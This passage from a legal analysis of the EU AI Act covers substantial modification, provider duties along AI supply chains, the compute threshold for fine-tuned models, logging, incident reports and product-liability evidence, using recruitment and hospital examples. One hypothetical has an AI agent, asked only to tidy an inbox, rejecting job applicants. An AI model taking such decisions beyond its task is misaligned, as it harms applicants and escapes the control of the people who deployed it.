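Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, allows a firm not to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance are not substantial modifications.

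*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a hypothetical retailer. The retailer buys a tool for screening job applications, whose conformity assessment covers ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer would then have to document and assess the video feature, which the vendor may never have seen.

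Schnurr then changes one thing about the case at a time, but does not say how each variant should be decided. The last column of the table gives the fact that the answer most probably depends on.

| Change | Who makes it | What probably decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool screens applicants for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Whether the assessment covered recruitment generally or only entry-level shop jobs |
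| Periodic retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such shifts |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist, through the vendor's own settings page | Retailer | Whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings it offers |
| A newer general-purpose model under the tool, which significantly affects accuracy | Vendor | Whether the assessment anticipated a change of model |

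The extension to all jobs looks the most likely to be substantial, since the assessment was for entry-level roles. The new settings look the least likely, because a vendor that offers a control can be expected to have considered its use. Even if the change of model is substantial, nobody takes over any duties, because the vendor is already the provider and would just owe a new assessment. The developer of the new model doesn't become the provider of the recruitment tool, even though its model caused the shift in accuracy.

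In every variant, the point of comparison is the initial assessment, which the vendor writes. Schnurr observes that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its tool for many jobs, data sources and settings keeps responsibility for most of what its customers do with it. A vendor that describes the tool narrowly does less work at the start, and its customers become providers more often. That is bad for a rejected applicant if the customer is a retailer that can't inspect the model, let alone correct it.

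Schnurr wants the definition to exclude routine updates so that firms are not discouraged from improving their systems. Many small updates could then add up to a very different system without any one of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests periodic reviews of their combined effect as a possible backstop, but notes that these would add to firms' compliance work. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published the paper in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. These members would benefit from a high threshold, though that does not affect whether the argument about discouraging improvements is sound.

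### Changing the purpose but not the software

A firm can become a provider without changing an AI system's code. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has repurposed a general-purpose system for recruitment.

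The answer is less obvious if the company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its staff. People in HR still rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr leaves open whether this makes the company a provider. The same doubt arises at a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark students' work by hand using those answers. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems.

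Hacker and Holweg take a stricter view in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that a company immediately becomes a provider if its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results and use no other AI in the process. The views differ partly because the examples do, since screening candidates is closer to a hiring decision than summarising their CVs. The Act also lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, which might cover the summaries. But the law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

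Hacker and Holweg consider their rule manageable because the Act requires companies to teach staff which uses are high-risk. That argument has been weaker since July 2026. The amended Article 4 requires companies only to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, not to guarantee any particular level of it. A company could now meet its training duty and still become a provider because of how one recruiter used an AI system.

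AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem harder. Schnurr imagines a general-purpose system that gains access to outside tools and is connected to an organisation's information systems. It might then take steps that serve a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. If a manager asks an agent to clear a backlog of email, for instance, the agent might sort the job applications it finds there and decline the weakest. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a party that modifies the intended purpose, and it is hard to say that either the developer, who sold a general assistant, or the manager, who asked for a tidy inbox, did so.

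According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help to establish that the agent was high-risk when it declined the applicants, but not whether the developer or the employer had to assess it. An applicant who wanted the fault corrected would need to know which of them had that duty.

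### When a permitted update harms another firm's product

Schnurr's hospital case involves four high-risk AI systems, each from a different vendor and with its own conformity assessment. Before an operation, one system estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days. An anaesthesia system uses that score when it suggests doses. After the operation, a ward alarm uses the score to set each patient's threshold, which is tight for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones to spare staff constant false alarms. A fourth system helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on the ward alarm's output.

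The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarm's vendor validated its product against the old scores, so the update can make the alarm perform worse even though the alarm itself has not changed. If the update moves some patients into a lower risk class, the alarm will go off only at worse readings, and the discharge system may then rate those patients as fit to go home.

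Nobody clearly takes over any duties here. The first vendor made a permitted change to its own system, and the alarm's vendor made no change. The hospital had connected the four systems before the update and modified none of them. Arguably, the hospital created a fifth, combined system and is its provider, but Schnurr finds it unclear where to locate the modification or how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital.

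The patients have some protection, because each vendor remains the provider of its own product and must monitor how it performs after sale. The alarm's vendor should therefore notice that alerts are coming late, if the hospital sends it the data. But the Act makes no firm responsible for the whole chain of scores, and the trouble began in the connection between two products. Product liability law deals with this somewhat better, because courts consider the foreseeable effects of connected products when deciding whether a product is defective. An injured patient could therefore claim against the alarm's manufacturer without showing that anyone had made a substantial modification.

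### The compute test for general-purpose models

Article 25(1) concerns AI systems, which people use through an interface. A model is the trained component inside a system, and providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. The Act does not specify when a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model provider. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025.

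Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says the Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

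Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a fine-tuner has 2 billion tokens of clinical notes and trains the whole model on them three times, which makes 6 billion tokens:

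6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁹) = 2.52 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 0.04% of the original compute. The model is the same size in both calculations, so the threshold is a third of the original tokens, or 5 trillion. The fine-tuner would have to repeat its work more than 800 times to reach it. The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together, and Orrick advises firms to keep a running total. Even if they do count together, a business that adapts models to hospital notes is very unlikely to come near the threshold.

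A firm could cross the compute threshold with much heavier training. Hacker and Holweg cite one estimate that the training after the initial phase may have accounted for 40% of all the compute behind OpenAI's o1 model. If an outside firm had done that work on a finished base model, it would have used two thirds as much compute as the base model's developer, which is twice the threshold.

Even a firm that becomes a model provider has duties only for its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. For instance, it can meet its documentation duty by adding the new data sources to the original documentation. Orrick notes that if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the Act's safety duties for such models.

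Below the threshold, the Act does not settle who must document the modification. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible, unless the fine-tuner markets the model under its own name. On that reading, the developer would have to keep records of training it did not carry out. The Act does not oblige a fine-tuner to report back, so the developer would need a contract to get the information.

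The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's announcement. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

### Measuring risk as well as compute

Hacker and Holweg object that compute is a poor measure of danger. Even a little fine-tuning can cause what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes markedly in ways nobody intended. A firm can also change what a system does without training anything, by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents, and the compute test does not detect these changes.

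They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a change could affect and how badly. A firm would become a model provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review revealed a major new risk. They apply this test to several examples:

- A firm fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. The firm is a provider, however little compute it used, because a review would have revealed the risk in such data.
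- A firm trains a chatbot on human feedback that omits psychological warning signs, and the chatbot gives suicidal advice. The firm is typically a provider.
- A firm connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and a worker gets hurt. The firm is not a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and not in the model. The worker would have to rely on liability law or the rules for high-risk systems.

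Their analysis addresses the draft threshold that the Commission put out for consultation. The final guidelines meet part of the objection, because compute is only an indicative criterion and the Commission may find a significant change on other grounds. But the guidelines still don't require a firm below the threshold to look for new risks.

Hacker and Holweg also want to soften the consequences of modifying a model. At present, a firm that does so either becomes a provider or has no duties concerning the model. Under their proposal, a firm that makes a substantial modification would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A firm that makes a minor one would review the consequences internally, keep a record and remain subject to ordinary liability law. To help trace faults, developers could deposit unmodified versions of their models in a voluntary repository. The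 developer would be responsible if the original model produced the same harmful output as the modified version, and the firm that modified it would be responsible if only the modified version did. New legislation could presume that a developer was at fault if it had deposited nothing, but the developer could rebut this with documents or by showing evidence to a neutral third party.

The two tracks are a sensible compromise because they give a small fine-tuner a task it can perform. The test for choosing between them is less convincing. Emergent misalignment is dangerous because nobody expects it, so a review on paper could easily miss it, and the firm conducting the review has a reason to find nothing. Testing the modified model would be more reliable, but Hacker and Holweg want to spare firms the expense of testing when they make only minor changes.

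Comparison with the original also works badly when a fault comes from the combination of a model and an adaptation. In the hospital example, the developer's update may have improved the model but stopped the fine-tuner's older adaptation from working with it. The updated model would pass the test on its own and the adapted version would fail, so the fine-tuner would get all the blame, although its product worked until the developer updated the model. An investigator would also have to test the adaptation with the old model.

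### Provider under one law, manufacturer under another

The revised Product Liability Directive uses product safety law's test for a substantial modification where one exists. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the AI Act's definition applies to AI because it is more specific than the general safety rules for consumer products. On their reading, a firm that becomes a new provider through a substantial modification also becomes a new manufacturer, provided it meets the directive's other conditions. They welcome this because firms would have only one test to learn.

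These cases show that the responsible firms often differ even when the definitions match. In every case where someone is injured, the product is assumed to be defective.

| Situation | Provider under the AI Act | Liable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer adds video analysis to a recruitment tool, which rejects a good candidate | The retailer, in place of the vendor | Nobody, because a lost job opportunity is not a loss the directive covers |
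| A fine-tuner adapts a model to clinical notes with little compute, and a patient is injured | Not the fine-tuner | The fine-tuner, as manufacturer of a defective component |
| A distributor sells a ward-alert product under its own brand | The distributor, in place of the first provider | The distributor and the original manufacturer |
| A company sells bedside monitors with another firm's AI alarm under its own name | The monitor company | The monitor company and the alarm's developer |

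The cases differ partly because the two laws treat the original firm differently. Under Article 25, the new provider replaces the old one, so a regulator deals with a single firm. The directive usually makes the new manufacturer liable alongside the original, so an injured person can sue more than one firm. The original manufacturer can escape liability if the defect arose only from a modification outside its control, but not merely because another firm put its brand on the product.

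The directive also applies whether or not a system is high-risk. An integrator whose health app falls outside the high-risk categories has few duties under the AI Act, but it owes compensation if a defect in the app injures someone.

Under the general product test, a modification counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, and Schnurr points out that it can even cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category. A hospital that altered a product to make it safer could therefore become its provider. If Hacker and Holweg are right that the AI Act's definition governs, the hospital could also become its manufacturer, which would give it a reason not to improve a mediocre product.

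### When the rules take effect

Article 25 does not apply yet. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it together with the other main rules on high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
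| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The ward-alert product in the hospital example is a medical device, so the 2028 date would normally apply to it. Some of the rules may never apply to it, because the Commission can limit several of them, including Article 25, where a product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

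A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A vendor could sell a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the provider's duties as long as it made only small updates. A firm that put its own name on that tool in 2028 might avoid those duties too, since rebranding does not change the design.

Because of the delay, the directive's product liability rules start almost a year before any high-risk system needs a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Until then, a court that uses the Act's definition of a substantial modification may have no initial assessment to compare the change against. Without one, it would probably have to use the directive's own test.

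Firms also lack most of the technical standards that would help them assess a modified system. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published.

The Commission has promised guidelines on the questions that Schnurr leaves open. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of a Commission notice, lists one set on responsibilities along the AI value chain (Article 25) and another on substantial modification. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline.

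## How can anyone find out which firm's work caused the harm?

The rules on defects and modifications depend on facts such as which version of a model was running, who had changed it and what the product did with its output. Different firms hold these facts and may not know of each other. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of how far a firm can see along the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A firm usually knows its direct contract partners but knows little about anyone beyond them.

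Schnurr explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that the provider of a high-risk system may not know who supplied its suppliers, and a supplier may not know that its product ended up in a high-risk system. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, uses OpenAI's GPT models. A company that built a recruitment tool on Copilot would deal with Microsoft and might have no contract with OpenAI.

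Firms know even less about each other when AI agents are involved. An agent assessing a job applicant may query a search engine, and the two services are connected only during that task. The search company does not know that its results influenced the decision. By the time anyone investigates, the same search may return different results, and only a copy in the agent's own records would show which results the agent had relied on.

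### What firms must tell each other

When a firm replaces the original provider of a high-risk system, for instance by substantially modifying it, Article 25(2) of the AI Act obliges the original provider to help. The amendments of July 2026 made this duty more specific. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the original provider must, where relevant:

- hand over enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies with the Act;
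- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. This exception makes sense only for systems that were not high-risk to begin with, and it matters most for general-purpose assistants. A developer can invoke it with one sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ranks job applicants with the assistant despite those terms becomes the provider and must correct any faults, but has no right to the developer's help under this rule. That is fair to a developer that never wanted such customers, but less fair if the developer also advertises to recruiters. The text makes no allowance for that case.

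Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose product goes into it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models by name to the list of supplies. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament's negotiating teams had pushed for this in the spring. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if their licence is open. The requirement seems hard to apply to a developer that lets anyone download its model, because the developer may never learn who its customers are.

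The Act leaves the details of the agreement to the parties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may publish voluntary model contract terms. Schnurr recommends that the parties also agree on what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide the information, since cooperation may break down in a serious incident, when it is most needed.

The European Union's amendments also added fines to the Act for breaching either rule. Once Article 25 applies, the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines apply to "providers and operators", which includes model developers but may not include a supplier that only sells data or a software tool. Article 25(4) binds both the supplier and the integrator, so a small integrator seems to be in breach even when its supplier is the one refusing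 to sign an agreement.

Integrators that use general-purpose models already have a right to some information under the European Commission's *Article 53*, whose duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must give them documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the AI Act. Developers must also prepare a fuller set that describes how they trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results, but it goes only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request.

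The European Union's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for integrators, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list omits evaluation results and update history. The general duty to explain limitations may oblige a developer to disclose more, but the maker of a ward-alert product could well learn how many parameters a model has and not how often it misreads clinical abbreviations.

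Article 53 has two further gaps. The documentation is for providers who intend to integrate the model into their AI systems, and a fine-tuner that only sells an adapted model may not count as one. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Passing information along a long chain

Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider of a high-risk system. In a bilateral arrangement, every supplier deals with the provider directly. The company with the recruitment tool would have one agreement with Microsoft and another with OpenAI. In a chain-based arrangement, each firm gets information from its own supplier and passes it on, so the company would deal only with Microsoft, which would ask OpenAI.

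Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, because it mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers. But a provider can't sign an agreement with a firm it has never heard of, and a product that combines several agents and models may depend on a dozen such firms. Schnurr therefore prefers the chain, which needs fewer agreements, uses what each firm knows about its own suppliers, and adapts when one of them changes. Recital 88 of the Act offers some support for the chain, because it refers to inputs that the provider itself has incorporated into the system.

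Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could show that it has no such contract by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. But those terms would not release a supplier that has such a contract and advertised for the high-risk use or knowingly accepted it.

This solution is practical, but it would largely write the accountability horizon into law. A firm two steps up the chain would owe the provider nothing under the Act, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what such a firm owes the intermediary. Information would reach the provider only through a series of private contracts, and it would stop at any contract that lacked a suitable clause. An intermediary might also prefer not to pass on bad news about its own product. The paper appeared in the same industry-supported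 series as Schnurr's work on modifications, and large suppliers would gain from a narrow duty. Still, nobody has shown how a provider could make agreements with firms it can't identify.

Schnurr distinguishes between "push", where a supplier volunteers information, and "pull", where the provider asks for it. Push suits updates, because a provider can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Pull suits investigations, where the questions depend on what went wrong. Information should also travel up the chain. A developer that hears from one hospital may put the failure down to chance, but if ten hospitals using different products report similar failures, the model is probably the cause. Schnurr suggests an industry database of incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity.

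### The trade secret objection

Suppliers object that sharing this information would expose trade secrets such as source code and model weights. They also worry that competitors could exploit performance figures and that attackers could exploit known weaknesses. Suppliers with thousands of customers fear a flood of speculative requests. If the duties become too heavy or uncertain, suppliers may refuse to supply high-risk uses, and medicine would lose useful products.

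The Act gives trade secrets some protection. Article 53 applies it to the documentation for integrators, and Article 25(5) applies it to the help that a new provider receives. Article 25(5) does not mention the written agreements between providers and suppliers, but according to Schnurr, recital 88 protects suppliers' trade secrets in those agreements too.

Schnurr proposes that the way suppliers share information should depend on how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general descriptions, share test results with individual providers under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. A provider could ask for more information about a component that strongly affects the system's risks than about a minor one. The maker of a ward-alert product could therefore ask a great deal about the model that reads the notes.

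This answers most of the objection, since very little of what an investigator needs is source code or weights. But the channel for the most sensitive material has no separate legal basis in the Act, as Schnurr notes. A contract could bring in a trusted third party, but sending information to a regulator instead of the provider would change who is owed the duty and would need official guidance. The channel is also better suited to checking a supplier than to finding a fault. A regulator might be satisfied that a developer had tested its model properly, while the integrator still did not know why the model misread a particular note.

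### Who keeps the logs

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of a ward alarm or a recruitment tool can therefore largely decide whether its logs include the model version or the text sent to the model.

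Providers and deployers must both keep the logs under their control. Deployers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months could therefore comply with the AI Act and still destroy the best evidence for a claim that a patient has years left to bring.

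The words "under their control" leave out much of what happens inside the model. Schnurr points out that a provider using a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs, and one using a cloud service may have only partial access. Agreements should therefore at least state whether the supplier keeps logs and when it will share them. Even logs that exist may be hard to find. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

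### Monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider that does this well will have records from many customers, which no single hospital or employer could assemble. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

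If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider has its own duty to report, under the European Commission's *Article 73*, as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the provider's report, counted from when it or the deployer learns of the incident |
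|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

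This ban protects evidence, but it binds only the provider of the high-risk system, so the developer of the model inside the system could release another update without breaching the ban. Schnurr also notes that Article 73 doesn't require suppliers to help with the investigation, so any duty to help has to come from the written agreement under Article 25(4). Developers of models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports doesn't cover this separate reporting duty.

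The amendments gave the AI Office an express power to order firms to keep data and documents. This power applies mainly where one company, or group of companies, developed both the model and the system, so the evidence was already in one place. It does not extend to medical devices or other products under Annex I. National authorities oversee most supply chains with separate firms, and the amendments give them no equivalent power.

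Article 73 also makes an exception for medical devices, limiting reports about them to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination. An injury caused by a missed alert would instead fall under the reporting rules of medical device law. Article 73's duty to investigate follows a report, so it probably wouldn't apply to such an injury either.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73.

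### What a claimant can obtain from a court

These reports go to authorities, and the agreements are between firms, so an injured person who wants evidence has to rely on other rules. In claims under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can make the other side hand over evidence (disclosure) and can treat something as proved unless the defendant disproves it (a presumption).

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. When deciding what is proportionate, the court must consider confidential information and trade secrets, including those of third parties. It can order measures to keep a trade secret confidential during and after the case, so secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse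 disclosure. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the claimant would otherwise receive very long log files.

Either side may have to disclose evidence. A manufacturer can obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs it for its defence. For example, the claimant might have to disclose how they used a health app.

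Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof with five presumptions, any of which the defendant may rebut. The directive does not specify how, so the last column of the table gives the arguments a defendant would most likely use.

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the defendant might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect | Other evidence that the product was as safe as the public may expect |
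| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Proof that the product was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Proof that something outside the product, such as a power cut, caused the failure |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Proof of another cause, such as an illness that was already beyond treatment |
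| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, but shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that the product worked properly or that the damage had another cause |

An obvious malfunction will be rare with AI. If a ward alarm stops working for an hour, anyone can recognise the fault, but one missed patient looks much like the misses that any alarm produces. American courts have a similar malfunction doctrine. The presumption about safety requirements will become more useful once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, because a system without the logging that Article 12 requires would probably trigger it.

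The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult suits AI best, because the directive expressly mentions technical and scientific complexity. The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. This helps claimants a lot where national law normally requires near-certainty, but it may add little where the law only requires that something be more probable than not. The most promising evidence is probably statistical, such as a drop in alerts at several hospitals in the week after an update.

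### When the defendant does not have the evidence

Suppose a patient sues the integrator, and the only copy of the failed request is on the developer's machines. Article 9 applies only to defendants, so it does not cover the developer. The directive does not define when evidence is at a defendant's disposal, so a court could include anything the integrator has a contractual right to demand. Under that reading, a thorough agreement under Article 25(4) would help patients too, but integrators might also have a reason to ask their suppliers for less.

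If the integrator has neither the evidence nor a right to it, the presumption for failing to disclose probably doesn't apply, because the integrator has withheld nothing. A firm that never kept a log could then be better off than one that kept a log and refused to disclose it. Mandatory logging rules reduce this advantage where they apply, and so does the presumption for excessive difficulties, since missing records are a good reason why a claimant can't prove more. A lack of records can also hurt the defendant, which must prove its own defences. For instance, a developer that blames the integrator's design needs evidence of what its model returned.

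The patient could also sue the developer and the fine-tuner, and each would then have to disclose its own evidence. But the patient may not know their names, and needs a plausible claim against each, which is hard to put together before seeing any records. The directive leaves national rules on disclosure before trial in place. The three-year limit for suing doesn't begin until the patient knows or should know who is liable, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. If a cloud platform isn't liable under the directive, the patient might have to rely on national rules about evidence held by third parties to get its records.

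These gaps weaken a claim against the integrator less than any other claim, because the patient doesn't have to prove which component failed. The missing evidence matters much more if the integrator is insolvent and the patient has to prove a case against the developer. It also matters for fixing the fault, because an integrator can compensate one patient without anyone finding what went wrong, and the fault may then go on harming patients at other hospitals.

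### The hospital example, record by record

In the hospital example, a developer updated its model, and a ward-alert product later failed to raise an alert for a deteriorating patient. Assume that this happens after August 2028, that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the product in full, and that the integrator buys the adapted model from the fine-tuner and has no contract with the developer.

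| Record | Who probably has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's notes and the staff's actions | Hospital | Whether the notes contained warning signs, and how staff responded |
| The alert log | Hospital and integrator | Whether the product raised an alert |
| The request to the model and the score it returned | Integrator, if it logged them; otherwise perhaps the developer, for a limited time | Whether the score was too low or the threshold too high |
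| The threshold and instructions in force that day | Integrator | Whether anyone adjusted them after the update |
| The model version that answered | Developer, and the integrator if it logged the version | Whether the failure came after the update |
| Tests of the adapted model | Fine-tuner | Whether the adaptation had worked before, and whether anyone tested it again |
| The old version of the model | Developer, if it kept it | What the product would have done without the update |

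The investigation would start at the hospital. If the notes contained almost nothing, the product may have been unable to detect the danger. If they did contain warning signs, the alert log would show whether the product missed them or the staff missed an alert. Patients can usually get their own medical records, but Article 9 doesn't entitle this patient to the hospital's other files, because a hospital that only uses the product is not a manufacturer.

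The next records to examine are the integrator's, and the patient can ask a court to order their disclosure. The score and the threshold have to be read together. For example, a score of 0.62 with a threshold of 0.70 shows why no alert appeared, but not which of the two was wrong. If the integrator logged only alerts, a patient who never triggered one would have no score to examine. That would be a serious weakness in a safety product, and Article 12 does not clearly prohibit it.

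To find out which number was wrong, an investigator would have to run the same notes again through the old and new versions of the model, each with and without the fine-tuner's adaptation:

- If the old version reads the notes correctly and the new one misreads them, with or without the adaptation, the update is the likely cause.
- If the new version reads them correctly on its own but fails with the adaptation, and the old version worked with it, the two no longer fit together.
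- If the new version still ranks this patient among the most urgent on the ward, but all its scores are lower than before, the integrator should have reset the threshold.
- If no combination recognises the danger, the notes were probably too sparse.

In practice, a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every combination in the test needs many runs. A general-purpose model may also handle ward notes poorly without adaptation, which would make the second comparison hard to interpret unless the investigator used notes from many patients.

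No party can run this test alone. The developer has the models, the fine-tuner has the adaptation, and the hospital has the notes, which it can't freely share because they are health data. Article 25(2) doesn't help the integrator, because the developer supplied a model and was never the provider of the ward product. Under Article 25(4), the integrator would have whatever access its agreement with the fine-tuner gave it. On the bilateral reading, it should also have an agreement with the developer, but on Schnurr's reading it would have to ask the fine-tuner to ask the developer.

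The old version may also be gone, since none of these duties requires a developer to keep a replaced model in working order. Without it, the integrator could still use its monitoring data to compare alert rates across all its hospitals before and after the update. A sudden drop would suggest that the update had triggered the problem, and could be enough for the patient to show that a defect was likely. It would not show whether the model, the adaptation or the threshold needed correcting, because a problem with any of the three would cause the same drop.

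## Who owes the affected person an explanation?

A court can order disclosure for someone who already has a claim, but a person turned down by a bank or an employer usually needs an explanation much earlier, to judge whether the refusal was a mistake. Two EU laws provide for such an explanation. The AI Act puts the duty on the deployer, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts it on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. The controller may be a supplier that the person has never dealt with.

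### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* contains the current text. A person can ask the deployer for an explanation under three conditions:

- The deployer took a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit. Systems for critical infrastructure do not count.
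- The decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The last condition depends on the person's own opinion, so they don't have to prove harm to get an explanation. The right also applies when a staff member made the final decision, as long as the AI's output was a basis for it.

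Under Article 86, the affected person can demand an explanation only from the deployer, not from the provider or anyone further up the chain. This makes sense because the deployer makes the decision, knows what else the file contained and can reverse the outcome, while the provider may never learn that the person exists. The person also knows whom to ask. But the article doesn't cover cases where the deployer does not know why the system produced its output. The written agreements between firms under Article 25(4) are for the provider's benefit, so the deployer has to rely on the provider's instructions for use, which must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.

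The patient in the hospital example probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the article covers only Annex III systems and the ward-alert product falls under Annex I.

### When Article 86 takes effect

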